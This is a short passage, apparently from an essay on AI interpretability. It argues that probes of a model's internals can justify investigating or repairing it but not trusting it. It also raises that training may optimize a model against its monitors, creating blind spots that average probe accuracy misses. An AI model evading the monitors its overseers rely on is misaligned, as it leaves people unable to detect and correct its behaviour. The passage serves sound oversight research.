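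A partial reading of a model's internals can justify investigating, delaying or repairing the model long before it can justify trusting it. Individual signals are probably stronger in larger models, at least for concepts that people can label. Whether the blind spots are also larger depends on which new concepts the models learn and how much their training has optimized against the monitors, and a probe's average accuracy measures neither.
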